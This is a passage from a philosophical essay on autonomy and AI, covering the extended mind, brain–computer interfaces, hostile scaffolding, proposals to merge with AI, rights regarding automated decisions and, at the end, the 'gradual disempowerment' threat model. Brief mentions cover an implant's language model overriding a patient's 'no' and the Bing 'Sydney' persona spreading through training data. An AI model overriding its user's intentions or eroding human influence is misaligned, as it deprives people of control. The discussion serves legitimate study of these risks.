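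All of this costs money, which might lead a small company not to run a trial at all. A narrower duty could cover only people who benefit and want to continue, and only for as long as the device remains safe. That could still be expensive, because many people may want to continue. *Brain–computer interfaces and personhood* (Sample, Aunos and colleagues, 2019) describes a study in which 14 people used a BCI at home. Seven chose to keep it when the study ended, and six of those seven could neither speak nor write.

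## Whether a closely integrated machine becomes part of the person

Rita Leggett felt that she and her seizure-warning implant had become one. If she was literally right, removing the implant took away part of her, not just a useful device. A serious philosophical argument supports that possibility, and it also supports the strongest case that integrating with machines can strengthen a person's autonomy.

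### Otto's notebook

Clark and Chalmers (1998), in *The extended mind*, discuss the video game Tetris, in which players fit falling shapes into gaps. A player can rotate a shape in her head in about a second, or on the screen with a button in about 0.3 seconds. Players often press the button to find out whether a shape fits, not just to put it in position. Clark and Chalmers then imagine a future player whose brain implant rotates shapes as fast as the button does. Most people would probably count the implant's work as part of her thinking, but the button does the same work, and the only obvious difference is that it is outside her skull.

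Under their parity principle, which generalises this comparison, a process outside the head is part of thinking if it would clearly count as part of thinking inside the head.

Their best-known example concerns memory. Inga hears about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art, remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street, and walks there. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, carries a notebook everywhere and writes down what he learns. He looks up the museum's address in it and walks there too. Inga believed that the museum was on 53rd Street before she recalled it. Clark and Chalmers hold that Otto also believed it before he looked, because the notebook does for him what memory does for her. They add an imaginary twin whose body and brain are identical to Otto's, but who once wrote down 51st Street by mistake and so walks there instead. If the twins believe different things about where the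 museum is, their beliefs are partly outside their heads.

A guidebook that Otto consulted once would not count. Clark and Chalmers list four features that make his notebook a clear case:

1. Otto rarely acts on a matter the notebook covers without consulting it.
2. He can get the information easily.
3. He automatically accepts what he reads.
4. He consciously accepted the information in the past, and it is there because he did.

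They consider the fourth feature arguable, because people may acquire some beliefs without consciously accepting them. The fewer of these features a case has, the less clearly the person has the belief.

Otto could lose his notebook, but Inga could also lose her memory through drink or injury, and nobody thinks her beliefs vanish when she falls asleep. Clark and Chalmers conclude that what matters is whether the information is generally available when the person needs it.

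Their argument about the mind also has a consequence for autonomy. If the notebook is part of Otto's memory, using it makes him no more dependent on something foreign than remembering makes Inga. Taking it away would leave him less able to act on his own plans, not more self-reliant. Everyone thinks with the help of language, writing and other people, so nobody would be autonomous if autonomy required an unaided brain. A closely integrated device may even serve a person's purposes better than a separate one, because she does not have to stop what she is doing to operate it.

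Clark has since applied the idea to generative AI, arguing in *Extending Minds with Generative AI* (2025) that building hybrid thinking systems is part of human nature. In an interview quoted by the education writer Stephen Downes, he said he expects people to get used to extending their minds with personalised AI, as long as what it stores is properly integrated with what their brains know. According to New Scientist, he doesn't regard such offloading as good or bad in itself, but he worries about what happens if the services become unavailable. *Position* (2026) goes further and argues for treating AI as part of the self. It would leave judgement, responsibility and self-reflection to the human, and it warns that AI designed to be comfortable may inhibit a person's growth.

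### Opportunities that need both human and machine

The philosophers Boris Essmann and Oliver Mueller make a related case for brain-computer interfaces (BCIs) without relying on Otto. They start from the capabilities approach of Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum, which measures how well a person's life is going by her real opportunities to do and be things she has reason to value. Essmann and Mueller use "cyberbilities" to mean opportunities that arise when a person and a neural device act together. A cyberbility is the opportunity a skill creates, rather than the skill itself. If a paralysed woman learns to steer a wheelchair through a BCI, for example, the chance to go to a friend's wedding is a cyberbility.

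A BCI user has to retrain her brain to produce signals that the decoder can read, while the decoder adapts to her, so the device changes how she acts as well as whether she can act. Essmann and Mueller therefore reject the common view that a BCI merely bridges a gap between intention and movement. They argue that, besides working, it should let the user endorse what she does through it, identify with the resulting actions and understand roughly what it contributes. It should also help her take part in social life and politics.

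Their account allows for some loss of control. A wheelchair that drives itself to the office lets its user earn a living, but she no longer plans the route or controls each turn. Most people would accept that exchange. Essmann and Mueller think the loss could become too great if the device began to influence her decisions or how she forms intentions. They give no threshold because they regard this as an ethical question that measurement cannot settle. So their account supports integration that widens a person's options, but not the claim that closer integration is always better.

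### Coupling is not constitution

Fred Adams and Kenneth Aizawa argue that Clark and Chalmers confuse being coupled to a process with being part of it. Two things are coupled when each continually affects the other. The heart supplies the kidneys with blood and the kidneys help regulate blood pressure, but only the kidneys filter the blood. Similarly, Otto's remembering may happen entirely in his brain, even if his notebook affects it. *Not Cheating on the Turing Test* (2022) calls this alleged mistake the coupling/constitution fallacy.

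Adams and Aizawa also think that real thinking involves states that have meaning in their own right. The marks in Otto's notebook refer to a museum only because English speakers use them that way, whereas Inga's brain can represent the museum without such a convention.

Clark replies that he never claimed the notebook thinks by itself. A single nerve cell doesn't think either, but it can be part of a system that does. He also doubts that everything in the head has meaning of its own, since a person can calculate by picturing written numerals, which get their meaning from convention.

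This reply answers the charge that the argument rests on coupling alone, since Clark and Chalmers also rely on the role the notebook plays. But a critic can reverse the parity principle by imagining Inga's recall taking place on paper, instead of Otto's notebook inside his head, and say that it would then not be remembering. Which case someone starts from seems to depend on whether they already think that minds can extend beyond the head.

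Other philosophers avoid a yes-or-no answer. According to *Hallucinating with AI* (2025), thinking always involves both a person and her surroundings, and the useful question is how far it is spread between them. The paper also describes a "second wave" of theorists, who hold that a tool need not resemble anything in the brain to extend a person's thinking. A calendar can do so because it does something her memory does badly. This view suits AI better than the parity principle does, because a chatbot does many things that no part of a brain does in the same way.

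Whether Otto's notebook is part of his mind or only a support for it matters little for his autonomy, because he needs it to run his life either way. It matters more whether the notebook serves his purposes.

### When a tool serves somebody else

Unlike a notebook, an adaptive machine usually has a target that somebody has set. Fairclough's *A Closed-Loop Perspective on Human-Computer Symbiosis* describes systems that monitor signals from a user's brain and body and try to change her state. If such a system detects frustration, it might offer help, and if she is still frustrated a minute later, it might play calming music. It records which response worked, and over months it learns how to influence this particular person.

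Fairclough thinks this could make computers far more helpful, but only if users give up some control. He also asks whose goals the system would pursue. A system designed to raise productivity at a company could benefit the board at the expense of the employees whose brains it monitors. More accurate monitoring would not help the employees, since it could also be used to push them harder.

In *Hostile Scaffolding*, Timms and Spurrett develop this worry into a general objection. Cognitive scaffolding is anything outside a person that changes the mental demands of a task, such as a calendar or a map. They call it hostile if it undermines the interests of the person doing the task and serves those of someone else who helped place or shape it. A badly designed calendar is therefore not hostile if a rival merely happens to gain from the user's missed appointments.

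They distinguish shallow scaffolding, such as a sign or a reminder, from deep scaffolding, which does a significant part of the mental work. A slide rule is deep because moving it carries out a multiplication. Their main example of deep hostile scaffolding is the modern slot machine. On early mechanical machines, a player could watch the reels and learn something about her real chances. On electronic ones, a random number generator selects the result, and the reels are an animation that displays it.

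Suppose each of three reels shows 20 positions, one of them a jackpot symbol. The chance of a jackpot appears to be 1 in 20³, or 1 in 8,000. If the software draws from 100 hidden positions for each reel, and only one is the jackpot symbol, the real chance is 1 in 100³, or one in a million, so a player who judges by the visible reels overestimates her chance by a factor of 125. The designer can make most of the hidden positions blanks, which allows a bigger and more tempting jackpot.

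Casinos also use scaffolding that adapts to the individual. In 2005 the casino company Harrah's planned a system to estimate how much each player could lose before she stopped. Shortly before she reached this "pain point", an employee would bring her vouchers. The best customers disliked the interruptions, so casinos turned to less obtrusive methods, such as sending credits straight to the machine. The casino changes the player's task of deciding whether to continue so that she stays longer.

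Kim Sterelny argued that this kind of exploitation was unlikely to be a serious problem, because people share most of the tools they think with, which helps keep those tools reliable, and because exploiting someone through them would usually cost more than it brought in. Both points seem weaker for a personalised AI assistant. Other people don't see the answers it gives one user, so they cannot notice if those answers are skewed, and a company can adjust the answers for millions of users at little extra cost.

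Hostile scaffolding undermines the inference from "this is part of how she thinks" to "this makes her more autonomous". It does not refute Clark and Chalmers, since Timms and Spurrett rely on a similar idea, that outside structures can do part of a person's thinking. A defender of integration can still say that the remedy is to give users control over what their devices are for, rather than to keep the devices at a distance.

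### Otto's conditions applied to three devices

The four features of Otto's notebook give different results for newer devices:

| Condition | Paper notebook | AI assistant that updates itself | Implanted decoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular use | Met | Met by heavy users | Met for anything the user does through it |
| Easy access | Met | Met while the service runs | Met while the signal and software work |
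| Automatic acceptance | Met | Often met, but often unwise | Mostly met |
| Past endorsement | Met | Met only for what the user chose to store | Not met for the decoder's settings |

The AI assistant does not easily meet the condition of automatic acceptance. Otto does not check his notebook, but a sensible user checks a language model's answers because some are wrong. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) concludes that a well-used model is "consulted, not extended". It instead uses José Hernández-Orallo and Karina Vold's term "AI extenders", which covers systems that add to a person's abilities whether or not she trusts them automatically. The paper's conclusion seems right for most uses but may be too strict as a general rule. People sometimes check their own memories too, for instance by going back to see whether they locked the door, and they might come to trust an assistant automatically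 for a narrow task such as storing addresses.

Past endorsement is a bigger obstacle. Suppose Otto replaces his notebook with an assistant, and an overnight update makes it give the museum's address as 51st Street. If past endorsement is not required, the assistant's maker has given him a new belief while he slept. If it is required, he does not have that belief, but most of what the assistant can tell him is also not part of his mind, since he never accepted it. Clark and Chalmers ask whether Otto would believe something that a person had secretly written in his notebook, and they leave the question open. People can hold beliefs that somebody else planted, but such beliefs are a poor basis for governing one's own life, so past endorsement may matter for autonomy even if it is not necessary for belief.

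Besides storing facts, an assistant can influence what a person wants to do. Otto already wanted to see the exhibition when he opened his notebook, whereas an assistant might suggest the outing. *Generative midtended cognition* (2024) uses drawing and writing to show how generative AI can help form a person's intentions, and lists unequal power and alienation among the risks. Otto's conditions do not cover this influence, because they concern what a person believes, not where her aims come from.

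The decoder fits the conditions awkwardly because it turns attempts into movements rather than storing beliefs. A better comparison is with the nerves from Inga's brain to her hand, which she never endorsed either. A blind man's stick is another useful comparison, because some philosophers think he feels the ground directly through it. According to *Consent in flux*, an implant may become part of an extended body rather than a tool if it is well integrated, under direct voluntary control and able to give sensory feedback. A decoder that a user steers without thinking about it could plausibly meet that standard when it is working well, though many decoders give only visual feedback.

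But an implant's software may also include a language model, like the one that changed a patient's attempted "no" to "yes" because other patients usually agree. Healthy nerves do not replace her answer with other people's. The software that carries her attempt could therefore be part of her body, while the software that replaces it with a guess works against her, even though both run on the same device.

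### Why protection does not depend on benefit

Clark and Chalmers suggest that interfering with a person's surroundings may sometimes be as serious as interfering with the person. On this view, a thief who burned Otto's notebook would have injured him as well as destroyed his property. Neil Levy turned this idea into a principle of ethical parity, with a strong and a weak form. On the strong form, changing the external things people think with is ethically equivalent to changing their brains, other things being equal, because both are part of the mind. On the weak form, the two are equivalent only so far as the same reasons for concern apply to both.

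*Against Strong Ethical Parity* opposes the strong form, and the weak one seems more useful. Burning Otto's notebook and damaging his memory would both ruin his plans, so that objection applies equally to both. But brain surgery can also cause bleeding, and a photocopy of the notebook would undo most of the harm of burning it. *Right to mental integrity and neurotechnologies* points out that proposals for a right to mental integrity mostly seem to assume that the mind is in the brain. If the mind extends beyond the brain, the right could also cover a phone.

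People may deserve protection even if their devices are not part of them. *The Epistemic Politics of AI Anthropomorphism* (2026) argues that even if an AI system only supports someone's reasoning, whoever disrupts that support needs a justification proportionate to what they cut off. It adds that the user often has the best evidence of whether using the system is helpful or harmful. This is true of what she wants from the system, but less true of its hidden effects, as the slot machine example shows.

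None of this implies that a protected device is good for its user. A craving is part of an addict, and a false memory is part of the person who has it. An implant could likewise be part of a woman and still nudge her towards its maker's products. The nudging would be worse because they were so closely joined, since the company would be tampering with her and not just with something she owns. An update that changed what the implant suggested might then call for the kind of consent doctors seek before a treatment.

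The protection should also belong to the user. If she wants an independent engineer to inspect her implant, the manufacturer should not be able to refuse by claiming that the device is part of her.

### The argument for merging with AI

Some technologists want healthy people to integrate with machines so that AI does not leave them behind. Elon Musk's version of the argument has four steps:

1. AI will become far more capable than people are now.
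2. People who cannot keep up will have little say in what happens. Musk has compared them to house cats.
3. People already extend their minds with phones and computers, but information passes slowly between the brain and the machine, especially on the way out.
4. A fast enough brain implant would remove this limit and let people keep up.

In 2017 Musk said computers can communicate at a trillion bits per second, while a person typing on a phone manages about 10. His figure for people is reasonable. Claude Shannon, who founded information theory, estimated that ordinary English carries about one bit per letter. The fastest typing Neuralink has reported, 40 words a minute, works out to about four characters, or 4 bits, per second. Speech at 190 words a minute carries about 19 bits per second in words, and somewhat more with tone of voice.

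These numbers show why an implant can matter so much to Brad Smith, who cannot speak. They give much less support to the fourth step. Someone who can already talk to a computer would gain little from an implant that matched the speed of speech. To gain more, she would have to decide what to say faster than she could say it, and a faster connection does not speed up her thinking.

Nick Bostrom made a similar objection in *Superintelligence* (2014), before Musk founded Neuralink. A paralysed patient may accept surgical risks such as infection and bleeding, but a healthy person has little reason to, because a screen and a keyboard provide most of the same benefits. The eye already sends the brain nearly 10 million bits per second, so the difficulty is in making sense of information rather than receiving it. Brains also lack a common format for ideas, so an implant cannot simply copy a thought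 from one person's brain to another's. To think faster, people would need to upgrade nearly the whole brain, which Bostrom thought amounted to building an artificial intelligence.

Later work has weakened some of these points. Decoders do not need a common format, because engineers train each one on its own user's brain. Less invasive devices could reduce the risks of surgery. But today's speech decoders pick up words that a person has already formed, so they do not resolve Bostrom's main objection, which is about understanding.

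Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, gave a different reason for merging in a 2017 blog post called *The Merge*. He argued that two species competing for dominance would come into conflict, and that merging was probably the best outcome for humans. He later helped found Merge Labs, which announced itself in January 2026 with OpenAI as an investor. The company says it wants to bridge biological and artificial intelligence to increase people's ability and agency. It hopes to connect with nerve cells through molecules and ultrasound instead of electrodes in brain tissue. OpenAI said at the time that such interfaces would give anyone a natural way to interact with AI, and that AI would help interpret people's intentions from limited and noisy signals.

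These are research aims, not results, and they come from people with money at stake. Achieving them would largely answer Bostrom's worry about surgery. But an AI that infers intentions from a weak signal has to supply much of the content itself, and this is when shared control is most likely to override the user. Altman's argument about conflict also assumes that merged humans could compete with machines that have no human part. If the human part slows the system down, a company that cares only about speed will leave it out.

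Merging could also reduce the autonomy of people who don't want to merge. *Ethical considerations for the use of brain–computer interfaces for cognitive enhancement* (Gordon and Seth, 2024) includes inequality among the issues these devices raise. If employers came to expect implants, a healthy woman would have to give up her career to refuse one, and her consent to surgery would be much less free than that of a patient who chose an implant to regain her speech.

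### Whether the human part would still decide

Even if merging works and the machine part becomes far more capable than the human part, that difference alone does not stop the person from making the decisions. For example, a passenger who cannot drive still decides where her taxi goes.

The number of bits she contributes does not settle the matter either. If she has 1,000 equally likely options, picking one takes about 10 bits. If the machine first narrows them to three, she supplies only about 1.6 bits. But refusing surgery takes a single bit, and it may be the most important decision she makes that year. Musk's argument therefore relies on the wrong measure, because a faster connection could carry millions of trivial choices while the machine made the important ones.

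Clark and Chalmers note that a coupled system performs worse when its external part is removed. Removing the human part might instead improve performance if the machine were far more capable. *Extended Cognition and the Internet* quotes Clark's view that the organism "remains the core and currently the most active element" of human thinking, and the word "currently" leaves room for that to change. The paper also proposes that some systems may work the other way round, with a machine at the centre that draws on people. A worker who answered an AI system's questions all day would be to that system roughly what the notebook is to Otto. Schneider (2024) argues that many people are already becoming nodes in a global network of this kind.

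Smart, Clowes and Clark (2025), in *ChatGPT, extended*, examined whether a machine can have an extended mind. They connected a language model to a searchable store of 58 of Clark's publications so it could answer questions about his work, and concluded that it did not qualify as an extended system. Their conclusion is about a model that looks things up in a database, so it does not rule out an extended mind in a machine that uses people as components.

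A person might still be in charge of a machine that would work just as well without her. A surgeon's skill does not depend on the patient's consent, but he has to stop if she refuses. A better test is whether the machine's behavior would change if her values changed and its programming stayed the same. For example, the system would pass if it started turning down work trips when she came to care more about her children than her career. This is the tracking condition again, with the person herself as the source of the reasons.

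A system could pass that test and still leave her with little control if it had gradually shaped what she wanted. She would need some way to form a view without its influence, such as time away from it or advice from people it did not select. Switching the device off would leave someone like Smith unable to communicate, so it should let him turn off the suggestions and keep using the cursor.

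## What people are owed when a machine decides about them

Brad Smith chose his chat app and can stop using it, but someone whose application for a loan or a benefit is turned down by software did not choose that software and cannot switch it off.

Some of these refusals are plain mistakes. Huq (2020), in *A Right to a Human Decision*, retells the case of Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman denied federal housing assistance because an automated background check flagged her in error. The mistake was discovered only when one conscientious person looked into the result. Taylor clearly had a complaint, but it is less clear whether a machine can wrong somebody when it makes no such mistake.

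Suppose Ana, who runs a catering van, asks her bank for a €10,000 loan. The bank's software estimates a 15% chance that she will not repay, and the bank refuses everyone above 10%. The estimate is accurate in the sense that about 15 of every 100 applicants like her default. By refusing all 100, the bank also turns away about 85 people who would have repaid. The policy is still sensible if the bank loses much more on a bad loan than it earns on a good one.

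### Being considered as an individual

Ana might say that the bank looked at people like her but never considered her. Grant, Behrends and Basl (2023) argue in *What we owe to decision-subjects* that decision-makers owe duties of consideration to the people they decide about, and that automated systems sometimes lead them to violate these duties. Solove and Matsumi (2024) add that automated decisions often rely too much on what can be put into numbers, which changes the decision itself. The bank's data might include Ana's income and missed payments but leave out the contract she has just signed to cater for a school.

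Huq replies that human judgement also depends on generalisations. A loan officer who heard about the school contract would have to judge it by how similar contracts had turned out for other people. If generalising about applicants were wrong in itself, every lender would be doing wrong. The bank could also include the contract in the data it gives the software.

It is still fair to make the more modest complaint that the bank ignored relevant evidence it could easily have obtained. How much evidence a decision-maker should seek depends on the stakes. *The Right to be an Exception to a Data-Driven Rule* (2022) proposes judging data-driven rules by individualization, uncertainty and harm. On that approach, a court deciding whether to jail somebody before trial should look harder for exceptions than a bank deciding on a small loan.

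Generalisations are more troubling when a machine is used to establish what somebody did. Huq adapts an example from the philosopher Martin Smith, in which a laptop shows a blue screen 90% of the time. A friend walks past and sees that the screen is blue, while the absent owner only infers it from the odds. The friend has better grounds for blaming or punishing someone over the blue screen. Only the friend's belief meets Nozick's third condition for knowledge, which is that the person would not hold the belief if it were false. The owner would have believed the screen was blue whatever it showed.

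Now suppose the software accuses Ana of lying about her income because 90% of applicants with her spending pattern lied. It would accuse her even if she had told the truth. Huq traces the objection mainly to deterrence, since a penalty that does not depend on what people did gives them no reason to behave well. He points out that deterrence is the state's interest rather than the individual's. But Ana has an interest too, because honesty would not protect her. Statistics can therefore be good enough to refuse her a loan but not to punish her. Requiring evidence about her own conduct protects her standing as someone who answers only for what she did.

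### Giving and hearing reasons

Ana might accept the bank's use of statistics but object that nobody told her why it refused her or listened to her reply. Vredenburgh, in *The Right to Explanation*, bases this complaint on an interest in "informed self-advocacy", which consists of three abilities:

- *Representation* is the ability to have one's interests and values taken into account when others make the rules.
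- *Agency* is the ability to plan one's behaviour around the rules. Ana cannot improve her chances next year if she does not know what counted against her.
- *Accountability* is the ability to get mistakes and unfairness corrected afterwards.

Vredenburgh's real example is a model that Washington, D.C. introduced in 2009 to help decide which teachers to fire. The model was complex and proprietary, and teachers who lost their jobs could find nobody to explain why. Her fictional example is Josef K. in Kafka's *The Trial*, who never learns what crime he is accused of. People run Kafka's court, and Vredenburgh says her argument applies equally to opaque bureaucracies. It therefore supports a right to an explanation from whoever decides, rather than a right to a human decision.

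She limits the right to hierarchical institutions that people cannot reasonably avoid, including private ones that distribute goods important for justice. A bank plausibly qualifies if people need credit to carry out their plans. It would then owe Ana a causal explanation of which rules and facts led to the refusal, and a normative explanation of what justifies those rules.

Huq points out that governments often act without giving reasons, as when the US Supreme Court declines to hear a case. He also argues that a machine's decisions have reasons behind them, because its designers chose the data and the goal in advance. That is true, but Ana cannot use those reasons unless somebody tells her what they are. Karlan and Kugelberg (2025), in *No right to an explanation*, accept that an explanation is sometimes the only way to catch an unjustified decision, but think such cases are too rare to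 support a right. Their argument is stronger against a right based on accountability than against one based on agency, since Ana could use an explanation to plan even if the decision was justified. Elanor Taylor (2023), in *Explanation and the Right to Explanation*, argues that the kind of explanation people have moral reasons to want may be difficult or impossible to extract from automated systems. If so, one option is to use simpler systems for decisions that people need to understand.

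Hearing people's reasons can also lead to new errors. In Psyche's *What should you do when a machine's decision does you wrong*, Huq imagines that most complaints about exam grades come from wealthy parents whose children deserved their low marks. A bank might hear appeals from 25 people it refused because of false records and 300 it refused correctly. A reviewer who accepts 80% of the justified appeals and 10% of the unjustified ones would correct 20 errors and make 30 new ones.

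How serious this is depends on what the reviewer has to judge. If Ana says that a debt on her record belongs to another woman with the same name, the reviewer can settle the matter with a document. If she says she will work harder than other caterers, the reviewer can only guess. A right to correct factual errors therefore avoids much of Huq's problem, though people with time and education will still use it more. It also gives Ana the recognised authority to make a claim that somebody has to answer, which Darwall thought respect requires.

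### Being judged by someone who could be in her place

Kiel Brennan-Marquez and Stephen Henderson (2019) argue in *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment* that in a democracy, the people who make decisions should themselves be subject to such decisions. This defence of human judgement would hold even if machines became more accurate. Their main example is the criminal jury. A juror who convicts a neighbour knows that she could one day be the defendant, so the verdict is an act of self-rule among equals. A machine can never be in the defendant's position, and they suggest that courts will not be ready for robot jurors until robots also stand trial.

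Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2023), in *Role-Reversible Judgments and Related Democratic Objections to AI Judges*, replies that role-reversibility matters because it serves other ends, which AI judges might achieve differently. For example, if the point is to stop judges from treating others worse than they would want to be treated, regular audits of a machine might also prevent such treatment. This reply will not satisfy someone who thinks being judged by fellow citizens is valuable in itself.

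The argument is meant to protect equal civic rank, but it applies less well to Ana than to a defendant. Jurors are ordinary citizens, whereas a well-paid loan officer may never need to borrow €10,000 for a van. The bank also does not govern her. The argument applies better to a benefits office because it exercises public authority, though its officials may be just as unlikely to need the benefit.

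The later paper *Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice* (Henderson and Brennan-Marquez, 2023) connects role-reversibility with mercy, which it describes as essential to a humane legal system and impossible to automate. Huq answers that nobody has a right to mercy, because it is discretionary, and that officials can sometimes show it after an algorithm has imposed a decision. A court could therefore use a machine to calculate a sentence and let a judge reduce it. But the judge would need real power to do so, and a legal system without such a judge would be harsher even if no defendant had a right to mercy.

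### Dignity, killing and punishment

Many people say that autonomous weapons violate human dignity, though few would say this about a refused loan. *Lethal autonomous weapon systems and respect for human dignity* (Kahn, 2022) describes several obstacles to banning the weapons on this ground. People disagree about what dignity means, and opponents have not agreed on a feature that all autonomous weapons share, that other weapons lack, and that always violates dignity. A complete ban also seems implausible if a limited use could serve a good cause.

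Kevin Jon Heller (2023) made a sharper criticism in *The Concept of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*. He argued that opponents of autonomous weapons compare machines with an idealised human, when real soldiers stereotype people, overestimate their own judgement and look for evidence that confirms what they already believe. He also objected that a ban based on dignity would apply even if the weapons led to fewer civilian deaths.

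Schwarz and Renic (2025), in *On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason*, answer that the case against these weapons holds even if soldiers are not good, as long as they can understand what a violent death is, which a machine cannot. They also accuse Heller of comparing real soldiers with an imagined machine. They describe existing targeting software whose users may approve as many as 80 targets in an hour. This is good evidence that software can degrade human judgement, but it also means that keeping a human in the loop may not secure the understanding Schwarz and Renic value.

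Heller is right that the dignity argument cannot rest on how well soldiers behave. If it rests instead on their understanding of what killing means, its defenders still have to explain why a civilian should accept a higher risk of death to be killed by someone with that understanding. One answer is that such a soldier at least acknowledges the victim as a person, but that seems a weak consolation if the soldier fires because of a stereotype.

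Kahn proposes judging the weapon's action instead. In a just war, he says, an action respects dignity if it is militarily necessary, distinguishes combatants from non-combatants, does not target non-combatants and minimises incidental harm to them. This standard would protect civilians' moral status whether a person or a machine fires. Kahn leaves open whether any autonomous weapon can meet it. But he stipulates the standard, so someone who thinks a machine's choice is degrading in itself has no reason to accept it.

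In punishment and welfare, a machine may even protect people's dignity better than an official would. Huq points out that a human official may be hurried or hostile, and that people may find it humiliating to have a powerful stranger assess their faults. Ana might rather enter her debts in a form than explain them to a clerk she knows from school. But someone accused of a crime may want to face her accusers, so a preference for privacy in one setting does not show what dignity requires in another.

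### A right to a better machine

Huq concludes that people should have a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision" instead of a human one. This would require sound training data, compliance with industry standards, and respect for due process, privacy and equality. He would not use machines to make moral judgements or to predict things that have no good measure. On that basis he might reject the Washington teacher model too, since critics say nobody has a good measure of what an individual teacher contributes.

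Part of Huq's case is that human officials are inconsistent. In 2005 the US Supreme Court made the federal sentencing guidelines advisory, giving judges more freedom to depart from them. Huq treats the guidelines as a simple algorithm and the judges as its human override. One study he cites found that differences between judges then doubled, so that a defendant assigned to a harsh judge could receive six months more. Some studies also found that racial disparities grew. Huq acknowledges that disparity alone does not prove a system is flawed, because one first needs to know what punishment is for. But it is hard to see what purpose of punishment is served when a sentence depends on which judge was available.

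Statistical calibration, however, is a weak protection. If 8% of all applicants default, software that assigned everyone a risk of 8% would be perfectly calibrated but useless. Even with a calibrated score, if one group defaults more often than another, a lender using a single cut-off will usually turn away a larger share of that group's reliable payers. Huq recognises that the common measures of false positives cannot all be equal across groups at once, and treats this as a separate problem of equality. The right he proposes would therefore need to specify much more than calibration.

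It would also do little for someone the machine misclassified. Huq asks mainly whether the system that classified Catherine Taylor was flawed, not whether it made an error in her case. He is right that one error does not prove a system bad, and that fixing the system helps people who never appeal. But an agency can both audit its software and correct Taylor's record. If it only audited the software, her case would help lower the error rate, but she would still go without housing assistance.

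### What people find fair

Experiments can show which procedures people accept, but not whether those procedures wrong them. In *Understanding perception of algorithmic decisions* (2018), Min Kyung Lee had participants read about workplace decisions made by a manager or an algorithm. Participants considered the two equally fair for assigning and scheduling work, but the algorithm less fair for hiring people and evaluating their performance.

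*Having Your Day in Robot Court* (2022), by Benjamin Chen, Alexander Stremitzer and Kevin Tobia, found that participants considered human judges fairer than AI judges, but the gap shrank if the AI judge held a hearing and gave a decision that people could interpret. The gap seemed to depend more on doubts about the AI's accuracy and thoroughness than on whether it understood the litigant's perspective. This suggests that people would accept AI judges more readily if they believed them to be accurate, though it does not establish how much a proven record of accuracy would change their minds.

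For *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2023), Mireia Yurrita and colleagues asked 267 people to assess automated loan decisions in a situation close to Ana's. Explanations improved their ratings of how fairly the lender informed applicants, and a chance to contest the decision improved their ratings of the procedure. Human oversight had no detectable effect. In *What's the Appeal?* (2022), however, Henrietta Lyons and colleagues found that people preferred a human to review an algorithm's decision, and also wanted to take part in the review and get a quick answer. People may care much more about who reviews their complaint than about whether a human oversees the software.

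The outcome also affects these ratings. Ruotong Wang, Maxwell Harper and Haiyi Zhu (2020) found that people rated an algorithm as fairer when it decided in their favour, and that this had a larger effect than being told the algorithm was heavily biased against some groups. Most of this research uses imagined cases and predates widespread use of chatbots. Huq suspects that today's demand for a human decision-maker may be a matter of taste that later generations will not share, and an experiment at a single point in time cannot rule that out.

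### Article 22 and the European court

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in 2018, comes closest to granting a right to a human decision. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based "solely on automated processing" if it affects them legally or in a similarly significant way. This right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, if a law with suitable safeguards authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented. In the contract and consent cases, the organisation must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision.

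Ana's bank could therefore use its software lawfully if it could show that automation was necessary for the contract, but she could then ask for a person to review the refusal. Huq argues that such a right makes sense only as a right to human judgement after the machine has classified somebody. People design every machine and choose its data, so a right to just some human involvement would always be met. The GDPR does not specify how thorough the review must be, which matters because reviewers often defer to the machine, as Green warned.

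In *SCHUFA* (2023), the EU's Court of Justice considered the case of OQ, whom a bank had refused a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, supplied a poor score. SCHUFA kept the weights in its formula secret and said that its clients made the decisions. The court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the client "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the agency could deny having made a decision, and the bank could not explain a score it had not calculated. The court also treated Article 22 as a prohibition that applies even if nobody invokes it. The ruling gives people like OQ someone to address their claim to, but it does not specify how strongly a bank must rely on a score. A score that is one factor among several may therefore fall outside the ruling.

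In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month after an automated credit check. The court held that the customer was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually used to reach the result. Explaining how far different personal data would have changed the outcome could be enough, but a complex formula or a detailed description of every step would not. A company that claims the information is a trade secret must give it to the data-protection authority or court, which then weighs the competing interests.

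Ana's bank might tell her that with three years of trading instead of two, her estimated risk would have been 9%. She could then wait a year and apply again, or point out that she has been trading for four. This explanation would give her much of the agency and accountability that Vredenburgh wants, but she would not learn from it why the bank set the cutoff at 10%, or have any say in where it should be.

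## Whether people keep collective influence as machines take over work

A person can have full control of their own machines and still lose influence along with everyone else. Suppose a port depends on 1,000 dockers to unload its ships. When they strike, the company has to negotiate and the government has to pay attention. The company then replaces them with automatic cranes. Each docker fully controls an AI assistant that answers their letters, and the managers control the cranes, but the dockers can no longer stop the port by striking.

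Checking for tracking and tracing would not reveal this loss, because the cranes respond to the managers' reasons and the managers can answer for what the cranes do.

### The argument for gradual disempowerment

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that something similar could happen to humanity as a whole, without any AI system seizing power. Their argument has six steps:

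1. Economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well, but nothing guarantees that they will continue to.
2. They serve people partly because people steer them on purpose, for example by voting, and partly because they cannot run without human work and thought.
3. If AI does the work and thinking, both kinds of influence weaken.
4. Where these systems already reward harmful behaviour, AI may pursue the rewards more effectively than people do.
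5. A loss of influence over one system makes losses in the others worse.
6. If the losses go far enough, people can no longer command resources or affect outcomes, and may struggle even to feed themselves.

| System | What it needs from people | What could change if AI provides it |
|---|---|---|
| Economy | Labour, and the wages that workers spend | Less income goes to workers, so their purchases guide less of what companies produce |
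| State | Taxes, soldiers, officials and general compliance | Governments lose less by ignoring citizens, and fewer people are in a position to refuse an order |
| Culture | Attention, and people who pass ideas on | Ideas can spread among machines even if they harm people |

The cultural part of the argument is the least familiar. The harm an ideology could do used to be limited because one that ruined its followers died out with them. AI systems could keep such an ideology going. Kulveit and colleagues' early example is "Sydney", an erratic personality that Microsoft's Bing chatbot displayed in 2023. Users posted their conversations with it online, the posts became training data, and other companies' models can now easily slip into the same personality. But people did much of the spreading, so the example does not show that a culture can survive without them.

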